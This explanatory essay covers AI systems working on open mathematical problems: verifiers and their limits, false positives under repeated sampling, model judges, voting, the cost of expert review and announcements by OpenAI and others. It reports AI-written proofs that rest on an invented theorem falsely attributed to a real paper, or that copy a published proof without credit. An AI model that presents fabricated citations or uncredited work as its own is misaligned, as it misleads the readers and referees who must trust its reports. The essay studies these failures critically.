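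Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems like this. It began as a pilot with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and each has its own verifier. *About FrontierMath* says that even a problem at the lowest of the four levels of importance, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old and have been worked on by at least two independent teams. The Hadamard problem was among those solved in the first months. An Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude, and in August Epoch AI provisionally credited the solution to AI.

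Some verifiers in the benchmark cannot settle their question completely, because the problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number and no program can test them all. The model must instead submit an algorithm, which the verifier runs on chosen numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a search to succeed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot, calls success on such a test strong evidence of a general solution. It also warns that a verifier may accept something less than the conceptual advance the mathematician had in mind, and that a company could devote a supercomputer to a search that needs little mathematical insight.

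On July 31, 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity", according to the change log in its *FrontierMath*. One problem was to find a surface with many singularities, points where it isn't smooth, such as the tip of a cone. A month earlier, Epoch AI had found that that problem's verifier couldn't yet handle one of the methods described in the prompt.

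The other problem was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that the knot can become a plain loop if its string passes through itself once. In the pilot, this problem had the highest rating, potential breakthrough. The algorithm would be a breakthrough because it works for every knot, and tests on examples can't establish that. A program can try it on only a finite number of knots, preferably ones whose answer is already known. The algorithm might get all of these right and still be wrong about others, or it might be correct but too slow to finish.

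A solution can also be too large for a program to check. In September Epoch AI removed a problem that asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that one small enough for the verifier exists. For many other problems, a program can test only one of the possible answers. It can confirm that an object has the required properties, but no number of failed searches shows that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution that its verifiers could accept.

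Passing a test also doesn't make a result important. The first problem AI solved on the benchmark was about hypergraphs, in which an edge can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and reports that three other models could also solve the problem at least some of the time. Epoch AI later removed this problem too, after deciding that it had never met the minimum standard for importance.

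The most serious limit is that most open problems are about whether something holds in every case, or why it holds, and the usual answer is an argument rather than an object. Epoch AI acknowledges that this keeps very many important questions out of the benchmark, and that AI may turn out to be especially good at the kind that can be included. Epoch AI considered requiring solutions in Lean but decided against it, partly because some problems are hard to formalise today, and partly because nobody can predict how much work it would take to formalise a solution that doesn't exist yet.

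Even comparing an answer with a stored one can go wrong. The original FrontierMath collection uses this method, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Programmers routinely test an algorithm on a limited number of cases, using short checks called unit tests. Stroebl and colleagues used unit tests to measure what happens when a model keeps generating solutions until one passes an imperfect test. The models they used, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now several generations old, so the exact numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the argument still applies.

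The researchers used two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a standard set of tests and a much larger extended set. They used the standard tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. With each model, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They counted how many of the programs that passed the standard tests failed the extended ones. One such program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The standard tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

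Weaker models produced such false positives more often, which limits the accuracy they can reach through repeated sampling. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, its accuracy can't rise above 80% however many programs it writes, because the tests accept the other 20% too. A strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will always be better. Several models in the study could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy through repeated sampling. Much of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests.

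The share of wrong solutions among the accepted ones also rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts were independent, because the easy tasks are solved first and later solutions come mostly from hard tasks. Suppose that each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half of the tasks and a 0.1% chance on the other half, and that on every task 1% of attempts are wrong but pass the tests. After one attempt per task, 96% of the accepted solutions are correct, since nearly all of them belong to easy tasks. After 1,000 attempts, every task has an accepted solution, but only about 54% of these are correct, and only 9% of those on the hard tasks.

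Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best policy for all four models they tried was to stop after at most five attempts, even if further attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all. The right penalty depends on the use. A hidden security flaw in software may do far more harm than a correct program does good. A wrong proof of a conjecture mainly wastes its readers' time, so a mathematician could reasonably make more attempts.

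But an open conjecture is like the hardest tasks in this study, in that nearly everything that passes an imperfect check will be wrong. The longer the search goes on without a confirmed success, the more reason a researcher has to doubt the next candidate that passes.

### Models that review proofs

The only automatic reviewer for proofs in ordinary language is another model. It can read an argument in any field, even if little of that field has been formalized in Lean, and it costs much less than an expert. But it can miss a gap or accept a false claim that sounds authoritative. When Epoch AI released the pilot of Open Problems, it judged that such reviews weren't reliable enough for advanced mathematics.

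Son and colleagues measured how reliable they were. Mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems with solutions, for about $600 per problem and its accompanying material. More than half of the problems were too hard for every model the group tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each problem, the researchers chose four correct and five wrong solutions written by models, and people read every derivation to confirm which were correct. In one wrong solution, the model correctly reduced the question to counting certain subsets of a group of symmetries. It then assumed that the number of these subsets equaled the number of another kind of object, and answered 170 instead of 11,504.

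The group asked four open models to score each solution from 1 to 10 and repeated this 64 times. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the top-ranked solution was correct for 67% of the problems, while a random choice among the nine would be correct 44% of the time. A correct solution ranked above a wrong one in 71% of pairs. Two older reward models, trained to give each answer a single quality score, did worse than chance. The worse one ranked the correct solution higher in only 21% of pairs.

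The researchers proposed a different method, consequence-based utility, which tests whether a solution helps a model with related problems instead of asking a model for its opinion of the solution. For each problem, the mathematicians had written up to two variants that become straightforward once someone understands the original. A model receives the original problem with one candidate solution as a worked example, then tries the variants, whose answers are known. The candidate's score is the share of those tries that succeed. The method in a correct solution should carry over to the variants, while a wrong solution should mislead the model or at least not help it.

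This worked better than direct judgement. With the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked solution was correct 76% of the time, and correct solutions ranked above wrong ones in 80% of pairs. The advantage remained on problems the model usually couldn't solve, the case that matters most for research.

It is still far from enough for a large search. Nearly half of the candidates in the experiment were correct. If only one of 10,000 candidates were correct and the method compared pairs equally well, it would rank about 2,000 wrong proofs above the correct one on average, compared with about 2,900 for direct judgement. Scoring every candidate with 64 runs would take 640,000 runs. Someone also has to supply the method with related problems whose answers are known. For an open conjecture, solved special cases might serve, but a wrong proof of the whole conjecture could still contain a method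 that works for the special cases.

These judges were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which probably review proofs more accurately. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's belief about equal distances provides some evidence of this, since an automatic system graded it before any person read it. In Washington University in St. Louis' *The Infinite Monkeys Aren’t Random Anymore*, a mathematician argues that this grader made the scale of the effort useful, and that generating many candidate proofs gains nothing without one. The mathematician had asked a public model to attack a hard open problem and found that it kept returning to the same reformulation in several runs, but couldn't tell whether this was a promising direction or a dead end.

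The essay also infers from the existence of a grader that OpenAI sampled many attempts and kept the successful ones. This is plausible, especially since OpenAI studied how the success rate changed with more computing, but a grader would also be useful for checking a single proof. One success shows that the grader can accept a correct proof of an important result. Its false positive rate depends on how many wrong proofs it accepted, which can't be determined from a published proof.

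### Majority votes

The easiest way to choose among many answers is to take the most common one. This needs no reviewer, and it works when wrong answers vary enough that the correct one is still the most common. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and each wrong answer at most 5% of the time, the most common of a few hundred answers will almost certainly be right.

In *When More Sampling Hurts* (June 2026), Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving, and sometimes gets worse, as the number of answers grows. With enough answers, the vote settles on whichever one the model is most likely to give. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among 100 answers is right about one time in ten, and a vote among 1,000 almost never. Coverage still rises with the number of answers, and ten answers include the right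 one 97% of the time.

Bay and Yearick measured the gap using published collections of model answers. In one collection, a very small Llama model had answered each of 500 competition problems 256 times. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%, and voting among more than about 64 answers helped little. On the grade-school problems from Brown's group, a larger Llama model eventually produced at least one correct answer to every problem, while voting levelled off at 87%. Stronger models would do better on both measures, but voting would still select a wrong answer when it was the most common one.

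Voting is even less useful for ambitious results. Two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match, so counting matching answers doesn't work. Models could vote on whether a conjecture is true, but this would not produce a proof, and the most common answer would probably follow what most mathematicians already believe. Before May 2026, such a vote might well have supported Erdős's mistaken belief about equal distances.

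A vote among reviewers makes more sense, since each only has to accept or reject a given proof. But different models tend to make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors were so strongly correlated that the nine were worth only about two independent votes. In the example with one correct proof among 10,000, two independent reviewers who both had to accept a proof would still accept, on average, about four wrong proofs and 0.8 correct ones, so an accepted proof would have only a 17% chance of being correct.

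## What human judgement contributes

People decide which problem to pose and which partial idea to pursue. Once a proof exists, they judge whether it is correct, new and important. If machine reviewers accept too many wrong proofs, people also have to sort through the ones that pass.

Choosing the problem changes the hit rate, since a system may almost always solve one conjecture and have no chance of solving another. Choosing a partial idea also changes it. In the earlier example, where only one of ten approaches can work, a run that picks an approach at random succeeds one time in 200. If a mathematician recognises the right approach and tells the model to use it, the rate rises to one in 20.

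People usually judge whether a result is correct, new and important after the model has produced it, so their judgement only helps to sort the output. But a referee's objection can improve the next attempt if someone passes it back to the model. People also sometimes judge importance in advance, as Bloom did when he chose 68 conjectures from the open Erdős problems. His selection probably lowered the share that were solved, because mathematicians have usually already spent more effort on important problems without solving them.

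### From 700 problems to five new answers

In December 2025 a team led from Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports unusually full figures on what happened to the output.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
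| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Responses that Aletheia's own verifier passed | 212 |
| Responses that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, rejected most of the responses. But of the 200 accepted responses that were graded, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Even if all 488 rejected responses were also fundamentally flawed, the verifier had accepted 22% of the flawed ones.

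Mathematicians then made a quick first pass. Most of them weren't experts in the relevant fields, and they accepted noisier judgements to cut the number of candidates to 27. A smaller group of specialists examined those carefully and consulted outsiders when they were unsure whether a result was new.

Of the 63 technically correct responses, 50 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, and the answer was often trivial. Many of these misreadings arose because the prompt didn't explain the website's conventions. "Convolution", for example, can mean two different ways of combining functions. A few lines of definitions might have prevented some of the misreadings and raised the hit rate. Other cases needed a specialist. Aletheia solved problem 75 as stated, and the website had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

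Eight of the remaining 13 answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solutions to five of those problems. It had produced its own proofs for the other three, and people later found earlier ones.

The ratio of 13 to 700, about 2%, is a poor measure of Aletheia's success rate. The 13 include the eight old results, and three of the five new ones settle only one part of a problem with several parts. Counting only new and complete solutions leaves two, or 0.3%, and one of those follows immediately from published theorems. The 700 is also a poor denominator because it includes unknown numbers of problems that were already solved or had faulty statements. The team couldn't check every response by hand, so the rejected ones may also contain correct proofs. Erdős problems also vary so much in difficulty that an average success rate across them isn't very informative.

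The figures are more useful as a measure of human work. People graded about 15 responses for every answer to the intended problem and about 40 for every new answer. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues published the full breakdown. They say that claims about AI speeding up science usually leave out the time people spend checking output that turns out to be wrong.

Feng and colleagues' specialists thought that none of the five new results would justify a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. The best was the result on problem 1051, which they call slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest. People and AI later developed it into a paper together. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

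### Whether a result is new

The slowest part of the Gemini study was checking whether the correct answers were already known and whether they addressed the intended problems. The count of new solutions had once been nine.

OpenAI had skipped this step two months earlier. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reported. "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers he had missed. The researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

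OpenAI's later paper on the work, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explains the label "open" more carefully. In practice, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. By that standard, 685 of the 1,105 problems on the site were open at the end of October. The paper also reports finding partial progress in the literature on ten other problems and a misprint in the statement of another. These finds are useful because Erdős scattered his questions over many disorganised sources, but they show skill at searching rather than proving.

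A formal proof doesn't help to establish novelty. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's system Aristotle translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that one of the problems, number 397, turned out to be essentially a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The mathematics was correct, but someone had to recognise the question. Problem 1089 was even harder to trace, because the answer is in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were solving a problem of Erdős's.

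A model may also reproduce an argument it learned in training without citing the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They searched the records of Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had copied the three rediscovered proofs and found none, but they can't rule out that its training data contained the ideas.

Machines can do much of this checking. GPT-5 and Aletheia both found papers that specialists had missed, and once someone has found an earlier solution, a mathematician can read it and determine whether it solves the problem. But a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a result is new, which is why Feng and colleagues treat their count of new results as an upper bound. The uncertainty is greatest for obscure problems, since specialists would almost certainly know if someone had already proved a famous conjecture.

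### The price of an expert reading

First Proof, a project started by eleven mathematicians, tests models on problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but not published. Its original paper, *First Proof* (2026), says the project covers only the final and best-specified stage of research, when people already understand the question and its setting. People have therefore already chosen the problem, and what remains is mostly deciding whether a proof is right.

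In February 2026 the organisers posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to solve them. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think had confidently produced proofs of all ten, two of which were correct. OpenAI then ran a model that it was still training, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days after posting the proofs, OpenAI lowered that number to five in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), because the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had convinced it that the proof of problem 2 was wrong.

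The round had no formal grading. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the models together solved at least six of the ten problems, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and it was sometimes unclear how much the people involved had contributed.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second round, in which the organisers ran the systems themselves, without human help, and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Four systems had 24 hours to answer ten new problems in one go. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine its work. Two or three referees read each submission without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections that the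 referee would trust a specialist to make without another review.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. There were 39 submissions instead of 40 because errors on OpenAI's servers kept ProofCouncil from answering problem 6. Technical faults also damaged some of Momus's runs. *ProofCouncil* (2026) says that the system's developers hadn't tried to keep its costs down and that a cheaper version could probably do about as well.

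The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days. If all of them worked both days, each submission took about a day and a half of expert time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submissions cost about $12 each. Even if a specialist were paid only $500 a day, checking a proof would cost more than sixty times as much as generating it. A thousand such proofs would cost $12,000 to generate and take one specialist about seven years to check.

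Checking takes so long partly because the proofs were often very careful about routine steps and vague about the hardest one. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submission deduced the answer in a few lines from an invented theorem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The invented theorem was practically the statement to be proved. On problem 5, the same system cited a result as true everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that any exceptions have a total size of zero. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-specialist could easily have missed the error.

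Some referees also had to work out whether a gap could be filled. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 relied on a supposedly known fact that isn't in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on it, decided it was probably true, and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix everything in ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10.

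Three systems solved problem 2 by translating a published proof to a new setting without properly crediting its author, the mathematician Richard Schwartz. He had adapted the problem from his recent theorem on how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band (a loop with one twist). ProofCouncil's version followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author would have faced a charge of plagiarism. The submissions still passed because the referees had instructions not to mark a correct proof down for bad citations. The seven solved problems are therefore stronger evidence of correctness than of originality.

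At least one proof, for problem 5, was both correct and original. ProofCouncil used a different argument from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The human authors had needed four to five weeks, while ProofCouncil's run cost $313.

The third round, in October 2026, used a scale from −1 to 1, with zero for a problem that a system declined to answer, so submitting nothing could score higher than submitting a bad proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, of the five systems tested, ProofCouncil had nine of ten problems correct and GPT-6 Astra seven. Siege, a set of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and was right on three of the other five. Declining saves the referees' time, but only if the system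 can identify its bad proofs.

### Choosing problems and partial ideas

People who can judge a finished proof may still be poor at predicting which problems a machine will solve. Larry Guth, who contributed problem 4 to First Proof's second round, had solved it in about two weeks while spending a third of his time on it, yet no system made substantial progress. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months of work over several years, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Ten problems are too few to establish a general rule, but here the time people needed was a poor guide to how often the systems succeeded.

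Someone with broader aims may gain more from narrowing the question. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, Goedecke describes trying to build a version of Branwen's loop, which pairs random facts and asks a model to connect them. The connections were vague. For instance, to link fungal networks to touch screens, a model proposed interfaces that use "the networked nature of mycelium", without explaining how. The output improved when he restricted the facts to mechanisms and gave the loop a specific problem.

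He picked a problem he knew well, which also made the valuable ideas obvious to him. With random topics, he often couldn't tell whether an idea was good. The loop produced a few ideas that he found new and promising, though he gives no count and nobody else rated them. His experience suggests that choosing the problem well can both raise the share of good ideas and make them easier to pick out.

It is harder to measure what people contribute by choosing which partial ideas to pursue. During the first round of First Proof, OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The model was also improving during this period. According to James Lee, one of the researchers, it could solve problems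 9 and 10 at first, later solved problem 6, and solved problem 4 two days after that. The successes therefore reflect a mix of better training, repeated attempts and human hints, and OpenAI's account does not separate their effects.

The people who announce AI results are often sophisticated mathematicians, and they seldom publish their prompts, so their own insight may have steered the search. Adamczewski and Bloom cite this as one of several difficulties that Tao raised in a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. First Proof's second round and the test on Bloom's 68 conjectures avoid the problem by excluding human help. They show that systems can succeed without it, but they can't measure how much a good hint would add.

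### The dispute over taste

The main reason to think people will stay essential is that, as Litt remarked about lemmas, finding the right statement is often much harder than proving it. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview published in September 2026, extends this point to mathematics as a whole. According to Li and Litt, models can carry out long calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but are still weak at intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions. Litt does see value in volume, though. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, he said he expected AI to have a significant effect because trying one more thing was becoming very easy.

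Problem 3 of First Proof's second round supports him. It concerns several independent events, each with the same probability p and its own weight. The task is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the events that occur is at least its average with probability p or more. The main insight was to connect this to a conjecture, almost forty years old, about how many groups of k numbers from a list must have a non-negative sum when the whole list does. A known partial result on that conjecture settles the question for every p up to 10<sup>−46</sup>.

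None of the four systems identified the connection to the old conjecture. ProofCouncil's submission came very close, because its central condition was a special case of that conjecture in slightly different notation. The submission proved the inequality for a family of values that the referees considered new, and it passed, but it did not cover the range that recognising the conjecture would have made possible.

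Other results count against a strong version of Litt's view. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture depended mainly on choosing the right thing to count, and ProofCouncil's proof of problem 5 depended on a lemma that the human authors hadn't used. Models can evidently find some crucial statements, at least when the final goal is fixed. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether models can also choose worthwhile goals, so this part of Litt's claim is largely untested.

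A model with imperfect judgement could still save mathematicians work. Suppose it could compare approaches to a single conjecture as well as the model in Khaitan's study compared whole conjectures, which was right in about 71% of pairs. If only one of ten approaches can work, the model would rank it about 3.6th on average, compared with 5.5th in a random order, so a mathematician who tried them in turn would save about a third of the work. With a thousand approaches, the right one would be about 291st on average instead of about 500th. That reduces the work by less than a factor of two, and many proofs would require the model to choose well several times.

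Models have also tended to grade proofs too generously. *QEDBench* (2026) compared model judges with human graders on university-level mathematics. The most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, gave marks up to 0.36 higher on average than the human graders' marks. This is a large difference, given that the human graders gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91. Newer models may be stricter.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the referee reports from First Proof into a harder test, in which a model has to find the errors that the referees found. The benchmark excludes one system whose proofs each contained many errors, and includes only submissions on which the referees agreed. This makes the reference answers reliable but leaves out the cases that divided specialists.

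Human taste is also an imperfect standard. In the product-design experiment by Girotra and colleagues, groups' rankings of their own ideas barely matched an outside panel's ratings. Mathematicians probably do better within their own specialities, where they get clearer feedback, but Bloom says every mathematician interested in Erdős problems would have chosen a different list.

Mathematicians agree more about the least and most important problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. They contrast these with problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and had been studied in many papers. Even a proof of a famous theorem can disappoint people who wanted to understand why the theorem holds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing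 maths problems* (2026) reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar complaint about AI companies' use of open problems as tests.

### Whether people limit the whole process

Having specialists read every candidate proof severely limits how many can be considered. If Lean can check the candidates first, specialists only have to read the proofs it accepts, however many candidates fail.

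Formally verified proofs still need some human review. When OpenAI announced ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If Lean accepts hundreds of proofs, this review can be more than the available specialists can handle.

When a model generates many attempts to prove a single famous conjecture, people have much less sorting to do, because experts have only one formal statement to check and already agree that the result would matter. If the proof can be written in Lean, the limit is how often the attempts succeed, and a mathematician's judgement helps most if she can tell the model which approach to take.

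Morse's proposal for millions of policy ideas is at the other extreme. No program can confirm that an idea for limiting climate change would work, and experts disagree about which ones deserve a trial. A panel that can read twenty ideas a day would see only 0.002% of a million each day. A model has to choose those twenty, so the panel can't pick a better idea than the best one the model selects.

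## What large batches of attempts on open problems have produced

Most public evidence about AI and open problems comes from announcements, and people seldom announce failures. Tao complains about this in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay that grew out of his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He adds that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used and how much of the solution was already in the literature. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) had quoted him on the "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He thought models were very good at combing long lists for easy problems, a job that people find tedious.

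An announcement that a model solved ten problems doesn't show how often it succeeds unless it also gives the number of problems tried and the number of attempts at each. A model that nearly always fails could still solve ten by trying many problems, or by trying each one 1,000 times. A mathematician who wants one conjecture settled needs to know the success rate per attempt before she pays for a run.

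An announced proof, if correct, shows that the system's success rate on that problem was above zero, which nobody could have been sure of beforehand. But people easily read more into it. Tao's template for the usual claim about AI is that some tools will, at some expense and with some supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. Two people can agree on every fact in an announcement and still disagree about what AI can do, because they interpret each "some" differently.

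### From one disproof to ten results

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős thought no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that give more pairs than the grid, by a factor that grows as a fixed power of n.

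Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper about it, so there is little reason to doubt it. Others soon built on it. For example, a paper by Bloom and three colleagues argues that another well-known conjecture is false for real numbers. That conjecture says that a large set of numbers must have nearly as many different sums, or nearly as many different products, as possible.

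According to OpenAI, nobody had trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. The proof came out of a broader test on a list of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom include it among the announcements for which the company hasn't disclosed what else the model tried. They also include a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Levent Alpöge presented the counterexample in July and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it.

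On August 1 OpenAI published ten more results, all from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as resolving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. One result concerns sets of points in which every two points are joined by a line in one of k colours. With two colours, six points are always enough to force a triangle whose three sides have the same colour. Astra proved that the number of points needed to force such a triangle grows faster than exponentially as k increases.

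OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or about $200 per result. People then used the same model to write up the arguments, and it formalised each one in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the $2,000 excludes the cost of training the model and of the human work around it.

The $2,000 total may also exclude the cost of every failed attempt. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post with the same title as the release, noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving. OpenAI called the ten results "a selection". Willison took the $2,000 as the price of each result, whereas OpenAI gives it as the total, but his objection holds either way.

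Epoch AI's test of Astra on Bloom's 68 conjectures gives an idea of how much a cost figure can omit when it covers only successes, because Adamczewski and Bloom also recorded the costs of the failures. Astra resolved five conjectures at least once. The cheapest successful attempts on those five cost $1,586 in total, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Someone who announced only the five solutions could truthfully have said that the tokens needed to find them cost about $1,600, less than 1% of what Epoch AI spent.

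Specialists also disputed how new the ten results were. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof about packing balls in spaces of very high dimension depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented this argument as its own. Another of the ten results shows that not every group (a set whose members combine according to certain rules) is "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. The key step in finding Astra's counterexample combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI at first claimed that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but later changed the wording.

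The dispute is mainly about credit, but it also affects what the results show about hit rates. A model is more likely to solve a problem that specialists have recently brought close to a solution than one on which everybody is stuck. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument about groups both creative and elementary, so the last step was still not easy to find.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

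On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had neither released nor named. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 "families". According to Techno-Science, a family may contain several proofs, alternative methods or consequences of the same discovery.

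The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000, but warn that the estimate is very rough. By their count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 results' problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples. The rest are mostly general arguments, which a program can't test unless someone writes them in Lean.

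The result that attracted the most attention concerns the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Problems. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the complex numbers at which it equals zero), which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. Nobody had ruled out zeros with a real part arbitrarily close to 1, and one of the manuscripts claims to rule out any above 7/8. Hindustan Times quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, who thinks that a person who did this would immediately receive a Fields Medal. But the release solves none of the Millennium Problems, as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) points out.

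About 42% of the 372 main results, or roughly 156, came with a proof in Lean. Someone has to read the other 216 or so to check that they are correct. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

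Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone could have read the rest so soon. The referees in First Proof's second round spent about a day and a half of expert time on each submission. At that pace, one specialist would need more than four years to review the remaining 719 manuscripts, and no single specialist could judge them all.

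Mathematicians' reactions were therefore mostly first impressions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at did better at citing other people's work. All three reactions appear in Infobae's late-November overview, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

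In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short comments by mathematicians, Roman Sauer recognises a trick from his own work in the model's solutions to problems 207 and 335. The trick, which he has used several times, replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. The model also used two papers that developed the trick. Sauer thinks the two problems could hardly be further apart, and he calls the solutions deeply creative. Tao saw a similar connection in the solution of Erdős problem 1196, which combined two existing ingredients in a new way.

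Some of the results in this release have been accepted on more than first impressions, since many of the solutions Epoch AI lists for Bloom's conjectures came from it. The most famous claims normally take months or years to review.

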